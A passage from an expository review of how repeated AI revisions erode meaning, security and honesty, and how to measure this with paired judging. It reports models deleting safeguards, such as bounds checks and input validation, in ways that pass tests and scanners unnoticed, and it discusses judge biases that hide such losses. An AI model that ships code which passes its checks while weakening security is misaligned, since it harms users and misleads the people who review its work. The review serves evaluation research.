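The raters may have missed the loss because they were asked about overall quality, not about how well the round-11 version kept the writer's meaning. In a separate test, people rated the fully trained system's edits 4.41 out of 5 for similarity. But they judged single edits, so their ratings can't show a drift that builds up over many edits.

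They may also have noticed the loss and thought it worth accepting. An earlier study, *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading because its raters both scored rewritten arguments from 1 to 5 on separate attributes and compared them in pairs to rank six versions. The table shows four of those versions.

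| Version | Appropriateness | Meaning kept | Fluency | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for appropriateness alone | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
| Human editors | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 |
| Model without this training | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 |
| Model trained mainly for similarity | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 |

The raters clearly saw the loss of meaning when asked about it, yet they gave the highest ranking to the version that lost the most. The instructions gave them background on appropriateness and told them to consider it alongside overall quality, which may have influenced their rankings. The top-ranked version was also the most fluent, so some raters may have chosen it for its prose.

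The fall in similarity may also overstate the loss of meaning. The human editors' rewrites had an automatic similarity score of only 0.391, lower than the 0.499 after 11 rounds in the later study. Yet raters gave them 3.48 for meaning, while a set of machine rewrites with a similarity of 0.359 got 2.96. A good editor can apparently replace most of the wording and still keep more of the meaning than these machine rewrites did. Some of the lost content is also abuse that the edit is meant to remove.

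For readers, the second explanation has somewhat better support, although nobody has asked raters to score the meaning of the round-11 versions. Neither study asked the writers. In the 2024 study, some raters complained that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the argument's position, in a few cases by changing a single word such as "not". An equally weighted version of the older system replaced "This is no different" with a claim that the government requires women to undergo screening for certain conditions before running for office. The writer never made that claim, though a reader might find the new sentence more informative.

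Whether to favor readers or writers depends partly on what would otherwise happen to the post. A moderator who would otherwise delete it may reasonably prefer a civil version that keeps half the point, but someone polishing their own post has no reason to give up the other half. Ziegenbein and colleagues also warn that automatic editing could become "tone policing", which would most harm groups whose ways of arguing differ from the norms in the training data.

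They recommend letting the writer accept or reject every suggestion. That is practical for one round, which produced about five passing edits per argument. Eleven rounds produced about 27, and a writer who approved them one at a time could still end up with a very different argument without noticing, unless they compared the final version with the original.

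## Code revisions that weaken security

A developer can check an edited program more directly than a reader can check an edited argument. A test suite checks function by running the program on fixed inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Security checks look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use, for example to read other people's records. A static scanner searches the code for patterns known to be dangerous, and an exploit test attacks the running program.

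*SecureVibeBench* (2025) sorts a model's code into four groups: incorrect, correct but vulnerable to a known attack, correct but suspicious because a scanner found a new risk, and correct and secure. A developer who only runs function tests can't tell the last three apart.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that built an operating-system command from outside input, which let an attacker insert commands. A model's repair added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The repair passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs. In 1,030 runs of seven coding systems, all based on GPT-4o-mini, the researchers confirmed 170 insecure repairs that passed the available checks. The repair itself introduced the flaw in 30.6% of these cases, or about 5% of all runs.

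Scanners make mistakes too. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) inspected 195 scanner warnings about code from one system, OpenHands, and confirmed only 44 as real threats.

### Ten rounds of improvement

For *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times under each of four types of request: add features, make the code faster, improve its security, or just "make it better". Each revision was the input for the next, and nobody corrected the code between revisions.

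The 40 chains of revisions produced 387 distinct vulnerabilities. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In one chain, the model responded to a request for speed by removing the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round. These checks stop a program from writing outside its allotted memory, but they take time to run, so deleting them can make the program faster without making it fail an ordinary test.

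The study's main result is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original programs had none, so the comparison must be with a later version, probably the first revision. Shukla and colleagues publish no results on whether the revised programs still worked. They observed that the code generally looked more sophisticated with each round, but they don't show that its measured functionality improved as security fell.

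In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs that already had security defences. In 43.7% of the 96 chains, the Semgrep scanner found more vulnerabilities after ten rounds with GPT-4o than at the start. The table compares the two studies by type of request.

| Request | Vulnerabilities (Shukla and colleagues) | Critical vulnerabilities (Shukla and colleagues) | Chains worse after ten rounds (Chen and colleagues) |
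|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| Improve it generally | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |
| Improve its security | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |

Requests for security did the least damage in both studies, but they still left more than a quarter of Chen and colleagues' chains with more vulnerabilities than they started with. (Four equal groups with these rates would average 41.0%, not 43.7%, so the exact percentages are a little doubtful.)

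Shukla and colleagues found that 27% of the security rounds made the code safer overall, mostly in the first three rounds, by adding input validation or fixing obvious memory errors. Later rounds often undid the gain, as the model added layers of encryption or validation that didn't fit together and replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own. About a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the security rounds were cryptographic errors, compared with 3–5% in rounds with other requests.

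### Deleted safeguards that trigger no warning

An obvious remedy is to scan every revision and reject any that adds a vulnerability. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-Nano, a small model from 2025, and compared it with other acceptance rules. They used Semgrep to count critical and high-severity vulnerabilities before and after ten rounds. They also had a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the code for security problems that a scanner might miss, such as a deleted safeguard. The table shows the share of chains that ended up worse by each measure.

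| Rule for accepting a revision | Worse by scanner | Worse by model review |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| No new scanner warnings | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Both of these | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0% | 2.1% |

With the scanner rule, hidden degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, but the scanner's own measure showed no damage. A scanner looks for dangerous code, so it can easily miss the removal of protective code.

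In one case, a user asked the model to simplify a program, and the model deleted the function that validated user input. Two scanners reported nothing new because the program still kept user input separate from its database commands, but it had lost one layer of defence. In another, a user asked for speed, and the model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded every error. In a third, a user asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model added a route that bypassed the permission checks.

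These cases explain why hidden damage gets past the scanner, but not why there would be more of it than with no rule. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their figures give this little support, since the model changed about 71,300 lines with the scanner rule and 72,000 without it. The increase may also be partly luck. The percentages correspond to 12 and 20 chains out of 96, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. It is clearer that some programs with clean scans were still damaged.

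### The four checks in SCAFFOLD-CEGIS

Chen and colleagues built SCAFFOLD-CEGIS to catch these deletions. Before each revision, it lists the parts of the program that matter for security, which they call anchors. It finds some by name, such as functions whose names begin with "validate" or "sanitize". It finds others by tracing back from a sensitive operation, such as a database query, to the code that guards it. It also looks for known defensive patterns and applies general rules, such as requiring every sensitive operation to go through a permission check.

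The system then accepts a revision only if it passes four checks:

1. *Correctness*: the program passes all its tests.
2. *Scanner warnings*: the number of critical and high-severity warnings has not risen. If $C_t$ and $H_t$ are these two counts after round $t$, the rule is $(C_t + H_t) - (C_{t-1} + H_{t-1}) \le 0$. Warnings per thousand lines, weighted by risk, must also stay within a tolerance.
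3. *Size of the change*: the numbers of added and deleted lines stay within set limits.
4. *Anchors*: the safeguards are still there. The system rejects a revision outright if a critical anchor is missing, asks for another attempt if a high-priority one is missing, and only warns about the rest.

Together, these checks form a non-regression rule that allows no increase in serious warnings in any round. Warnings therefore can't build up gradually the way the small changes to civil arguments did.

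If a revision fails, the system gives the model the reason and stores the lesson for later attempts. Strict checks block a lot of work, and the stored lessons recover some of it. The full system completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 66% without the stored lessons and 100% with no checks.

Hidden degradation fell from 12.5% to 2.1%, or two chains out of 96, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The system also changed about 58,200 lines, compared with 39,600 under the rule that combined tests with the scanner, so it didn't stay safe just by refusing to edit. However, Chen and colleagues don't report hidden degradation for versions with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the anchors. The programs were also short (25 to 392 lines), and another model's review is an imperfect measure of security.

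### Large rewrites of infrastructure code

Companies that rent servers and storage often describe what they need in text files, known as infrastructure code. A mistake in these files can leave data unencrypted or give someone too much access. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied 5,968 attempts to generate such files with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large. After each version, a scanner reported which of 30 security checks had failed, and the model had up to five chances to repair the file.

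The average pass rate rose from 73% to 83%, but some repairs broke checks that had previously passed. How often this happened depends on the counting method, because a check can apply to several resources in the same file. If a file sets up two encrypted storage areas and a repair leaves one unencrypted, the broad count records a regression, but the strict count misses it because the check still passes for the other area. However, the broad count wrongly records a regression if one area was encrypted and the other was not, and the repair changed neither.

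By the broad count, 13.8% of the attempts and 24.8% of the individual repairs included a regression, compared with 3.3% and 5.2% by the strict count. Agyekum and Santos treat the strict figures as the defensible ones, but the strict count misses partial losses, so the true rates are probably in between.

Repairs with a regression changed 140.1 lines on average, compared with 53.8 for the others. In 79% of them, the model had restructured the file by adding, removing or renaming whole blocks, which can lose the security settings in the old ones. A long edit is therefore a useful warning sign for infrastructure code. It may not be for other programs, since Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07 to 0.16) between the amount of code changed and the loss of security. An edit of only a few lines can weaken security too, for example by deleting a short validation function.

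By the broad count, 36.6% of the regressions disappeared in a later repair. Even so, Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third repair, because the pass rate hardly improved after that and fell slightly at the fifth.

### Repairs to code that already worked

An edit can also do harm by adding checks. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a program that needed one check that enough data remained in a message before it read a status code. The model added six checks. One of them could make the program skip a time field and then read that field's bytes as the status, which produced a wrong position record. The program still passed its tests because none covered a message of a length that triggered the error.

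A critic can also cause damage by reporting a fault that doesn't exist. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) tested Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench programming problems. The critics reported nonexistent flaws in working programs, and the model introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. Self-Refine did not reliably increase the share of correct programs and often lowered it. Smaller critics made this worse and also raised the total cost because they prompted more revisions. The study didn't measure security, but a false security warning could prompt the same kind of edit.

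### Revisions that fixed more than they broke

Other researchers have found clear benefits from revision. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) had five open models write programs for 1,404 tasks in eight languages. A scanner checked each program, and the model received the type of any weakness, a short hint and a request for minimal changes. After three rounds, the average share of programs that the scanner rated secure had risen from 70.74% to 79.43%, with most of the gain in the first round. In that round, Qwen2.5-Coder, the best of the five models, repaired nearly 8% of all programs and made fewer than 1% insecure. In later rounds, about 1–2% of programs went from secure to insecure.

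The same scanner gave the feedback and scored the result. If a model cleared its warnings by deleting a safeguard that the scanner couldn't recognise, the program counted as secure. Datta and colleagues didn't test whether the programs did what the task required. Their results are good evidence that models can remove the flaws a scanner reports, but weaker evidence that the programs became safer overall.

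Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, used stricter checks. Cheng built a course-management web application in three programming languages. It failed all 26 security tests and passed all 37 function tests. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each tried to fix one security failure at a time with the smallest possible change. After each attempt, the program had to pass that security test and all the function tests. If it didn't, the model could try once more after seeing the results and extra code.

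| Model | Fixed after one attempt | Fixed after up to two | Fixed with no loss of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 8 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 8 of 26 | 21 of 26 | 20 of 26 |

The repairs broke only three function tests in total. Cheng did not count new vulnerabilities, though, so some fixes may have weakened security elsewhere.

A follow-up, Cheng's *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), shows how much the size of the task matters. When ChatGPT-5 had to fix one known vulnerability in a limited set of files, it succeeded in all 20 cases within three rounds, without breaking the function tests. But when it had to find and fix the problems in a whole application, the PHP version never passed. From the second round, the attacks no longer worked but the application failed all its function tests, so a score for security alone would have rated it a complete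 success.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies started with different programs. Shukla and colleagues began with programs that had no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only stay the same or rise. About 29% of Datta and colleagues' programs were insecure at first, so there were many to repair. As with right and wrong answers, the same reviser could make the first set less secure and the second more secure.

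The successful studies also gave the model a specific fault to fix. A request to make secure code "more secure" identifies no fault and gives the model no reason to stop. But narrow edits can still be unsafe. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found that models produced working but vulnerable code more often when they returned only their changes than when they returned the whole program.

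Finally, the checks differed. Cheng's models received the results of both security and function tests after a failed attempt, while Shukla and colleagues passed every revision to the next round. Datta and colleagues had a security check, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest it could have missed some of the damage. No study has varied the starting point, the request and the checks separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

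### Newer models

Most of the evidence of harm comes from old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Agyekum and Santos used models that were available in December 2024. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Counting only critical and high-severity warnings, they found that 6.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's chains and 4.2% of DeepSeek-V3's got worse, compared with 10.5% of GPT-5-Nano's. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which included minor vulnerabilities.

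Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-round experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Related tests suggest that these models write safer code, though it is still sometimes insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared several generations of models on 119 programming tasks. Newer models were safer overall, but every model family still wrote some code that worked but was insecure. The newest proprietary models had also become worse at avoiding certain memory and integer errors.

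*PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in an older benchmark. That benchmark mainly checks that one known attack no longer works, so a patch could pass by hiding the crash or by breaking normal functions.

In the most relevant test of recent models, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three other models to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when that code was insecure.

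These models were adding code, not revising it repeatedly. But a revision loop also gives the model its earlier code to work from, so in the third round it could copy a flaw from the second. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to review the vulnerable code they had written, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

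## Measuring each attribute before and after an edit

A developer can run a test suite and a security scanner on each version of a program and see whether an edit improved one result while worsening the other. Most text has no such tools, so human or model judges have to score each attribute in both the original and the edited answer.

### A paired procedure

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at any edits, write down the attributes, a definition of each and the marking scale.
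2. Give the judge the draft and the revision separately and in random order, with the same prompt and no sign of which came first.
3. For each edit, record the change in every attribute.
4. For each attribute, report the average change and the share of edits that lowered it.

A developer who chooses the attributes after the edit can easily pick the ones the editor did well on. If the draft and the revision are also scored with different prompts, part of the measured change may come from the prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that judges apply their criteria differently depending on which answers they are comparing, and that small changes to a rubric can alter verdicts on safety. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shift with the order of the rubric and the labels on the scale.

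The last step matters because an average can hide losses. In an invented example, a judge scores the honesty of 100 answers before and after editing.

| Number of edits | Honesty change in each | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −2 | −60 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | +3 | +60 |
| **100** | **0 on average** | **0** |

Average honesty is unchanged, so a statistical test of the average would not detect a change. But 30 of the 100 edits made an answer less honest, and the people who received those answers gain nothing from the 20 that improved. If the 100 edits are a random sample, the true share of edits that reduce honesty is probably between 22% and 40%.

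### Hiding which version is new

Model judges tend to favour text labelled as newer. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. The dates never appeared in four of the six models' explanations for these verdicts, so reading the explanations would not have exposed the problem. The effect may be smaller in a current revision loop, because the models tested are old and a 75-year gap is a stronger hint than the labels "draft" and "revision".

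A record of earlier scores can instead lower a judge's marks. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts added a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had scored below the pass mark of 4. The earlier score was a random number, but seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the prompt included the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

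Telling the judge to ignore the note does not reliably work. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one summary, the drop was 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. The warning did help in a separate task, sorting business messages, but leaving the history out of the prompt is simpler and safer.

A judge can score style, helpfulness, safety and accuracy from one version, without knowing which version came first. To score fidelity, the judge has to know which text is the original. Scoring honesty often requires seeing the draft too, because a judge who sees only the confident "yes" about ibuprofen can't know that the same model had just written that the answer depends on the tablet.

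### Comparing the two versions claim by claim

To measure fidelity, honesty and factual accuracy, a judge can compare individual claims instead of giving each text a single score. The judge splits the draft and the revision into short statements that could each be true or false, then matches the claims across the two versions. The judge labels each matched claim as kept, weakened or strengthened, each unmatched claim in the draft as dropped, and each unmatched claim in the revision as added. The table applies this method to the ibuprofen answer.

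| Claim in the draft | Counterpart in the revision | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | None | Dropped |
| Ibuprofen can strain the kidneys | None | Dropped |
| Whether it is safe depends on the tablet | Yes, it is safe | Strengthened |
| A pharmacist should check | None | Dropped |

Added and strengthened claims need to be checked against evidence because they can introduce a falsehood. Here the strengthened claim is false for anyone taking ramipril. For dropped and weakened claims, the evaluator has to judge how much the reader has lost, since a good edit may drop many claims that nobody needed.

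*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) offers a scale for that decision, based on how much repair the shortened claim would need. A score of 1 means the claim needs no repair, and 2 means it lost a minor detail. A 3 means it lost an important qualification, but restoring that qualification would make the main message defensible. A 4 means the message needs substantial narrowing or rebalancing, and a 5 means it needs replacing. The "yes" would score 4 or 5, depending on whether the judge thinks a list of exceptions could fix it.

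A marked change is not always a fault. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had a model track the claims in 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the claims and softened another 38%, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 0.4% and softened 12%. Two PhD students then compared Astra's rewrites with the full papers. Most of the retractions they checked corrected an overstatement, so those retractions made the text more accurate but less faithful to the original. Most of the unsupported qualifications Astra added were redundant.

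A single score would have favoured the added qualifications. AI reviewers gave higher marks to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and lower marks when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. Human readers in a small study found the same rewrites harder to read.

Claim tracking is more reliable for comparing systems than for judging individual claims. When Liao and colleagues repeated the tracking with two other models, Astra's rewrites again had the most retractions under both, but the models agreed less on which claims Astra had retracted.

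### Changed claims that judges approve

Comparing claims is harder when the edit also rewords everything around them. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this by planting one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent water". Four judges saw the change by itself, then saw the same altered sentence in a passage that one of them, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded. In a third condition, the prompt for the reworded passage included a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, certainty, scope and cause. The table shows how often each judge wrongly said the meaning was unchanged.

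| Judge | Change alone | Passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The judges sometimes noticed the change. DeepSeek rejected a switch from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it in the reworded passage, calling it a minor shift. The checklist probably helped by making clear that such shifts count.

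Kaliutau found possible other changes of meaning in 20 of the 24 reworded passages examined. Such changes should have made the judges more likely to reject the passages, so their approvals are still mistakes. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording, or measure how often the checklist would make a judge reject a harmless paraphrase. With the checklist, GLM wrongly rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

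A developer can test a judge before trusting its marks by planting known changes in the text it scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives instructions for making a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence supports while keeping its facts, tone and length the same. A good honesty judge should give these sentences lower marks than the originals, but should not lower its marks for harmless rewordings.

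### The halo effect

Even with separate marks for each attribute, an overall impression can influence all of them. This is called the halo effect, and it may explain why some translators judged a smoother translation to be more accurate as well.

A simple model shows what the halo effect does to a mixed edit. Suppose a fraction $h$ of every mark comes from the overall impression and the rest from the attribute itself. If the true change in attribute $i$ is $\Delta_i$ and the average change across attributes is $\bar\Delta$, the judge records

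$$\hat\Delta_i = (1-h)\,\Delta_i + h\,\bar\Delta$$

Suppose an edit lowers honesty by 0.5 points but raises the average by 1.5, and a quarter of each mark comes from the overall impression. The recorded change in honesty is then $0.75(-0.5) + 0.25(1.5) = 0$, so the loss doesn't show. The ibuprofen edit, which lowered honesty by 3 and raised the average by 0.5, would still show a loss of about 2.1. The halo effect therefore hides small losses more easily than large ones, especially in edits that are otherwise good.

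In the pre-registered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for halo in 12 models that marked 2,377 student essays. The study measured halo as the correlation left between a judge's marks for different skills after a statistical model adjusted for essay quality and the judge's severity. The models averaged 0.26 on Portuguese essays, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters on English essays, so the models appeared to show more halo than people.

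That comparison mixed two languages and two marking schemes. When Sunkavalli then had the models mark the English essays on the same traits and scale as the human raters, and analysed all the marks together, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the typical model scored 0.19 and the two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the typical model scored 0.37 and the raters scored 0.53 and 0.59.

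Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, which seems right. The second comparison was not part of the original plan, and the human raters' halo scores were much lower, between 0.00 and 0.26, in an analysis that left out the models. Halo scores evidently depend heavily on how the researcher calculates them, so figures from different studies aren't comparable.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

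One way to reduce halo is to have the judge mark each attribute in a separate request, so that it hasn't just written down its other marks. When Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper models, the median halo score fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

Marking each attribute in a separate request isn't necessarily more accurate than marking them all in one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine datasets with human marks. The methods' accuracy was within five points, or not clearly different, in 23 of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset. The two clearest differences favoured using the whole rubric in one request, which raised accuracy by about six points for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners.

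Individual verdicts changed more than the accuracy did. The two methods gave different verdicts in 24.3% of cases for Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Some of this disagreement was noise, because sending the same whole-rubric request twice changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts respectively.

The two studies are compatible, partly because human marks can contain halo too. In HelpSteer2, one of the nine datasets, human marks for correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with marks for overall helpfulness. A judge that kept the two attributes apart would gain little accuracy against such labels. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, but they look worth the extra cost for mixed edits, where the question is whether attributes move in different directions.

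### Length and a confident tone

A list of criteria can also make a judge easier to sway. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small models pairs of summaries with the same content, then padded one summary or made its tone more assertive. When the models were asked only to pick the better summary, padding moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the longer one. When they were also told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, it moved 9–14%. An assertive tone had similar effects.

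This is compatible with the success of Kaliutau's checklist because the two prompts set different tasks. The checklist named particular changes to look for, while "accuracy" and "fluency" are so broad that a judge can reward almost anything under them.

Tapwal and colleagues had much better results when the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Padding and tone then changed at most 2% of verdicts. The paper gives no margins of error, and all five judges had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Still, quoting the evidence first takes little extra work and leaves a record that a person can check.

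Tone matters especially for honesty, because an editor can make a text sound more certain without adding evidence. If the judge rewards that certainty, the honesty score may rise even though the text has become less honest. Length is easier to handle, because a developer can record how much each edit changes it and check whether the apparent gains occur only in edits that made the text longer.

### Automatic factuality metrics

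Instead of asking a judge, a developer might use an automatic factuality metric, a program that scores how well a source supports a text. The scores are repeatable and inexpensive to produce, but features unrelated to facts may affect them.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics on summaries that contained errors. People had corrected each summary with as few changes as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 reworded or simplified the summaries without being asked to fix anything. A sound metric's scores should change after the corrections but not after the rewording, yet some metrics' scores changed more after the rewording. One of them, QuestEval, showed no meaningful improvement after the corrections.

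Irrelevant additions also raised scores. When Ramprasad and Wallace appended a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary, leaving the error in place, most of the metrics rose about as much as they did after a real correction, or more. Even empty phrases raised scores. The AlignScore for a summary about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added a sentence stating that the summary matched the document. Across many summaries, such additions typically raised the scores of the vulnerable metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as fixing the facts did.

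The most robust of the six was GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency with the source. The rewording and the padding had little effect on its ratings, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contained a false statement, it rated a true summary that contradicted the source above a faithful one in 3.1% of cases, compared with a 0.2% error rate when the source was true. These errors are rare, but they would reward silent corrections, which a lawyer summarising a witness statement needs to avoid.

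These metrics are a few years old, and newer ones may do better. A developer can test a metric by adding a control group, in which a person or model rewords the same drafts without changing any facts. If the control group's scores rise as much as those of the real revisions, the higher scores are no evidence that the revisions are more accurate.

### Noise and repeated scoring

Judges give slightly different marks to the same text each time, and this strongly affects the share of edits that appear to make an attribute worse. If an edit changes nothing and the marks are on a continuous scale, random variation alone will make the revision look worse half the time.

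A developer can reduce false alarms by counting only drops of at least one point. Suppose the errors in each mark are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two marks then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71 points. With the one-point threshold, an edit that changes nothing will appear to lower a given attribute 7.9% of the time, and at least one of four attributes 28% of the time if the errors are independent. Averaging four marks per attribute for each version cuts these figures to 0.2% and 0.9%.

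The developer can easily measure the noise by submitting some drafts twice, with the second copy in place of the revision. Any apparent loss between the identical copies must come from the judge.

Repeated scoring removes random errors but not consistent ones. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two scorings were enough to make every model's marks fairly repeatable. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model's marks differed more from a trained rater's than a second rater's did. The models also differed in severity. On the Portuguese essays, the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

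A paired comparison removes much of this problem, because a judge that marks everything 100 points too low does so for both versions. But the same judge has to score both. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the marks on the same essays by 133 points. A developer who scored the drafts before such an upgrade and the revisions after it would record a large drop that the edits didn't cause.

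Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix the mistakes they share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judges agreed with one another more than with the human scores on all seven datasets that used graded scales. Taking the median verdict of several judges never clearly beat the best single judge.

### What to report about the judge

Some common reliability statistics depend more on the texts than on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check which of ten required facts appeared in each of 180 short answers. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free answer key, so treating it as a measure of the judge's reliability would give a perfect judge the same poor rating.

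Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge is wrong in each direction. Haiku marked 10.4% of missing facts as present, but only 0.1% of present facts as missing. Many of the missing facts had a similar-sounding sentence in their place, and rewording an answer might likewise leave such a sentence where a caveat used to be.

A judge with these error rates would miss about one in ten dropped caveats. If edits dropped 30% of caveats, the measured rate would be about 27%, because $0.30 \times 0.896 + 0.70 \times 0.001 \approx 0.27$. A developer who knows both error rates can reverse this calculation to correct the total, but can't use it to correct the verdict on a particular edit. The error rates have to be measured on similar texts with known answers, which planted changes can also provide.

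### False alarms from testing many attributes

Measuring more attributes gives a developer more chances to find a loss that isn't there. At the usual 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm in $m$ independent tests, when nothing has changed, is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

If an edit changes none of the attributes and each is tested independently at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% for four attributes and 40% for ten. Holm's method corrects for this by ordering the $m$ results from strongest to weakest. The strongest must be significant at the $0.05/m$ level, the next at $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. The method treats that result and all the weaker ones as unproven. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared one criterion at a time with the whole rubric, four of the 27 differences looked significant, but only the two on learners' essays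 remained so after this correction.

The correction also makes real losses harder to detect. With ten attributes, the strongest result has to reach 0.5% instead of 5%, which takes more edits. A developer can reduce this problem by naming in advance the one or two attributes where a loss would do the most harm, such as honesty and safety for medical answers, and testing those separately. The developer can then treat apparent losses on the other attributes as tentative and check them on a new set of edits.

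## Scoring attributes separately and deciding which edits to accept

When a system revises thousands of answers a day, it's hard to have people or a large LLM judge score every attribute of every edit. A smaller model trained to predict those scores is faster. The developer also needs an acceptance rule for choosing between the draft and the revision based on their scores.

### A reward model with several outputs

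A standard reward model ends in a layer that turns the network's internal summary of a request and an answer into one number. A model with several outputs has one such layer for each attribute. If $f(x,y)$ is the summary, itself a long list of numbers, and $u_i$ is a list of learned weights for attribute $i$, the score is

$$r_i(x,y) = u_i^\top f(x,y)$$

Training requires answers that people have already marked on each attribute. If $m_i$ is the human mark, training makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

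$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - m_i\big)^2$$

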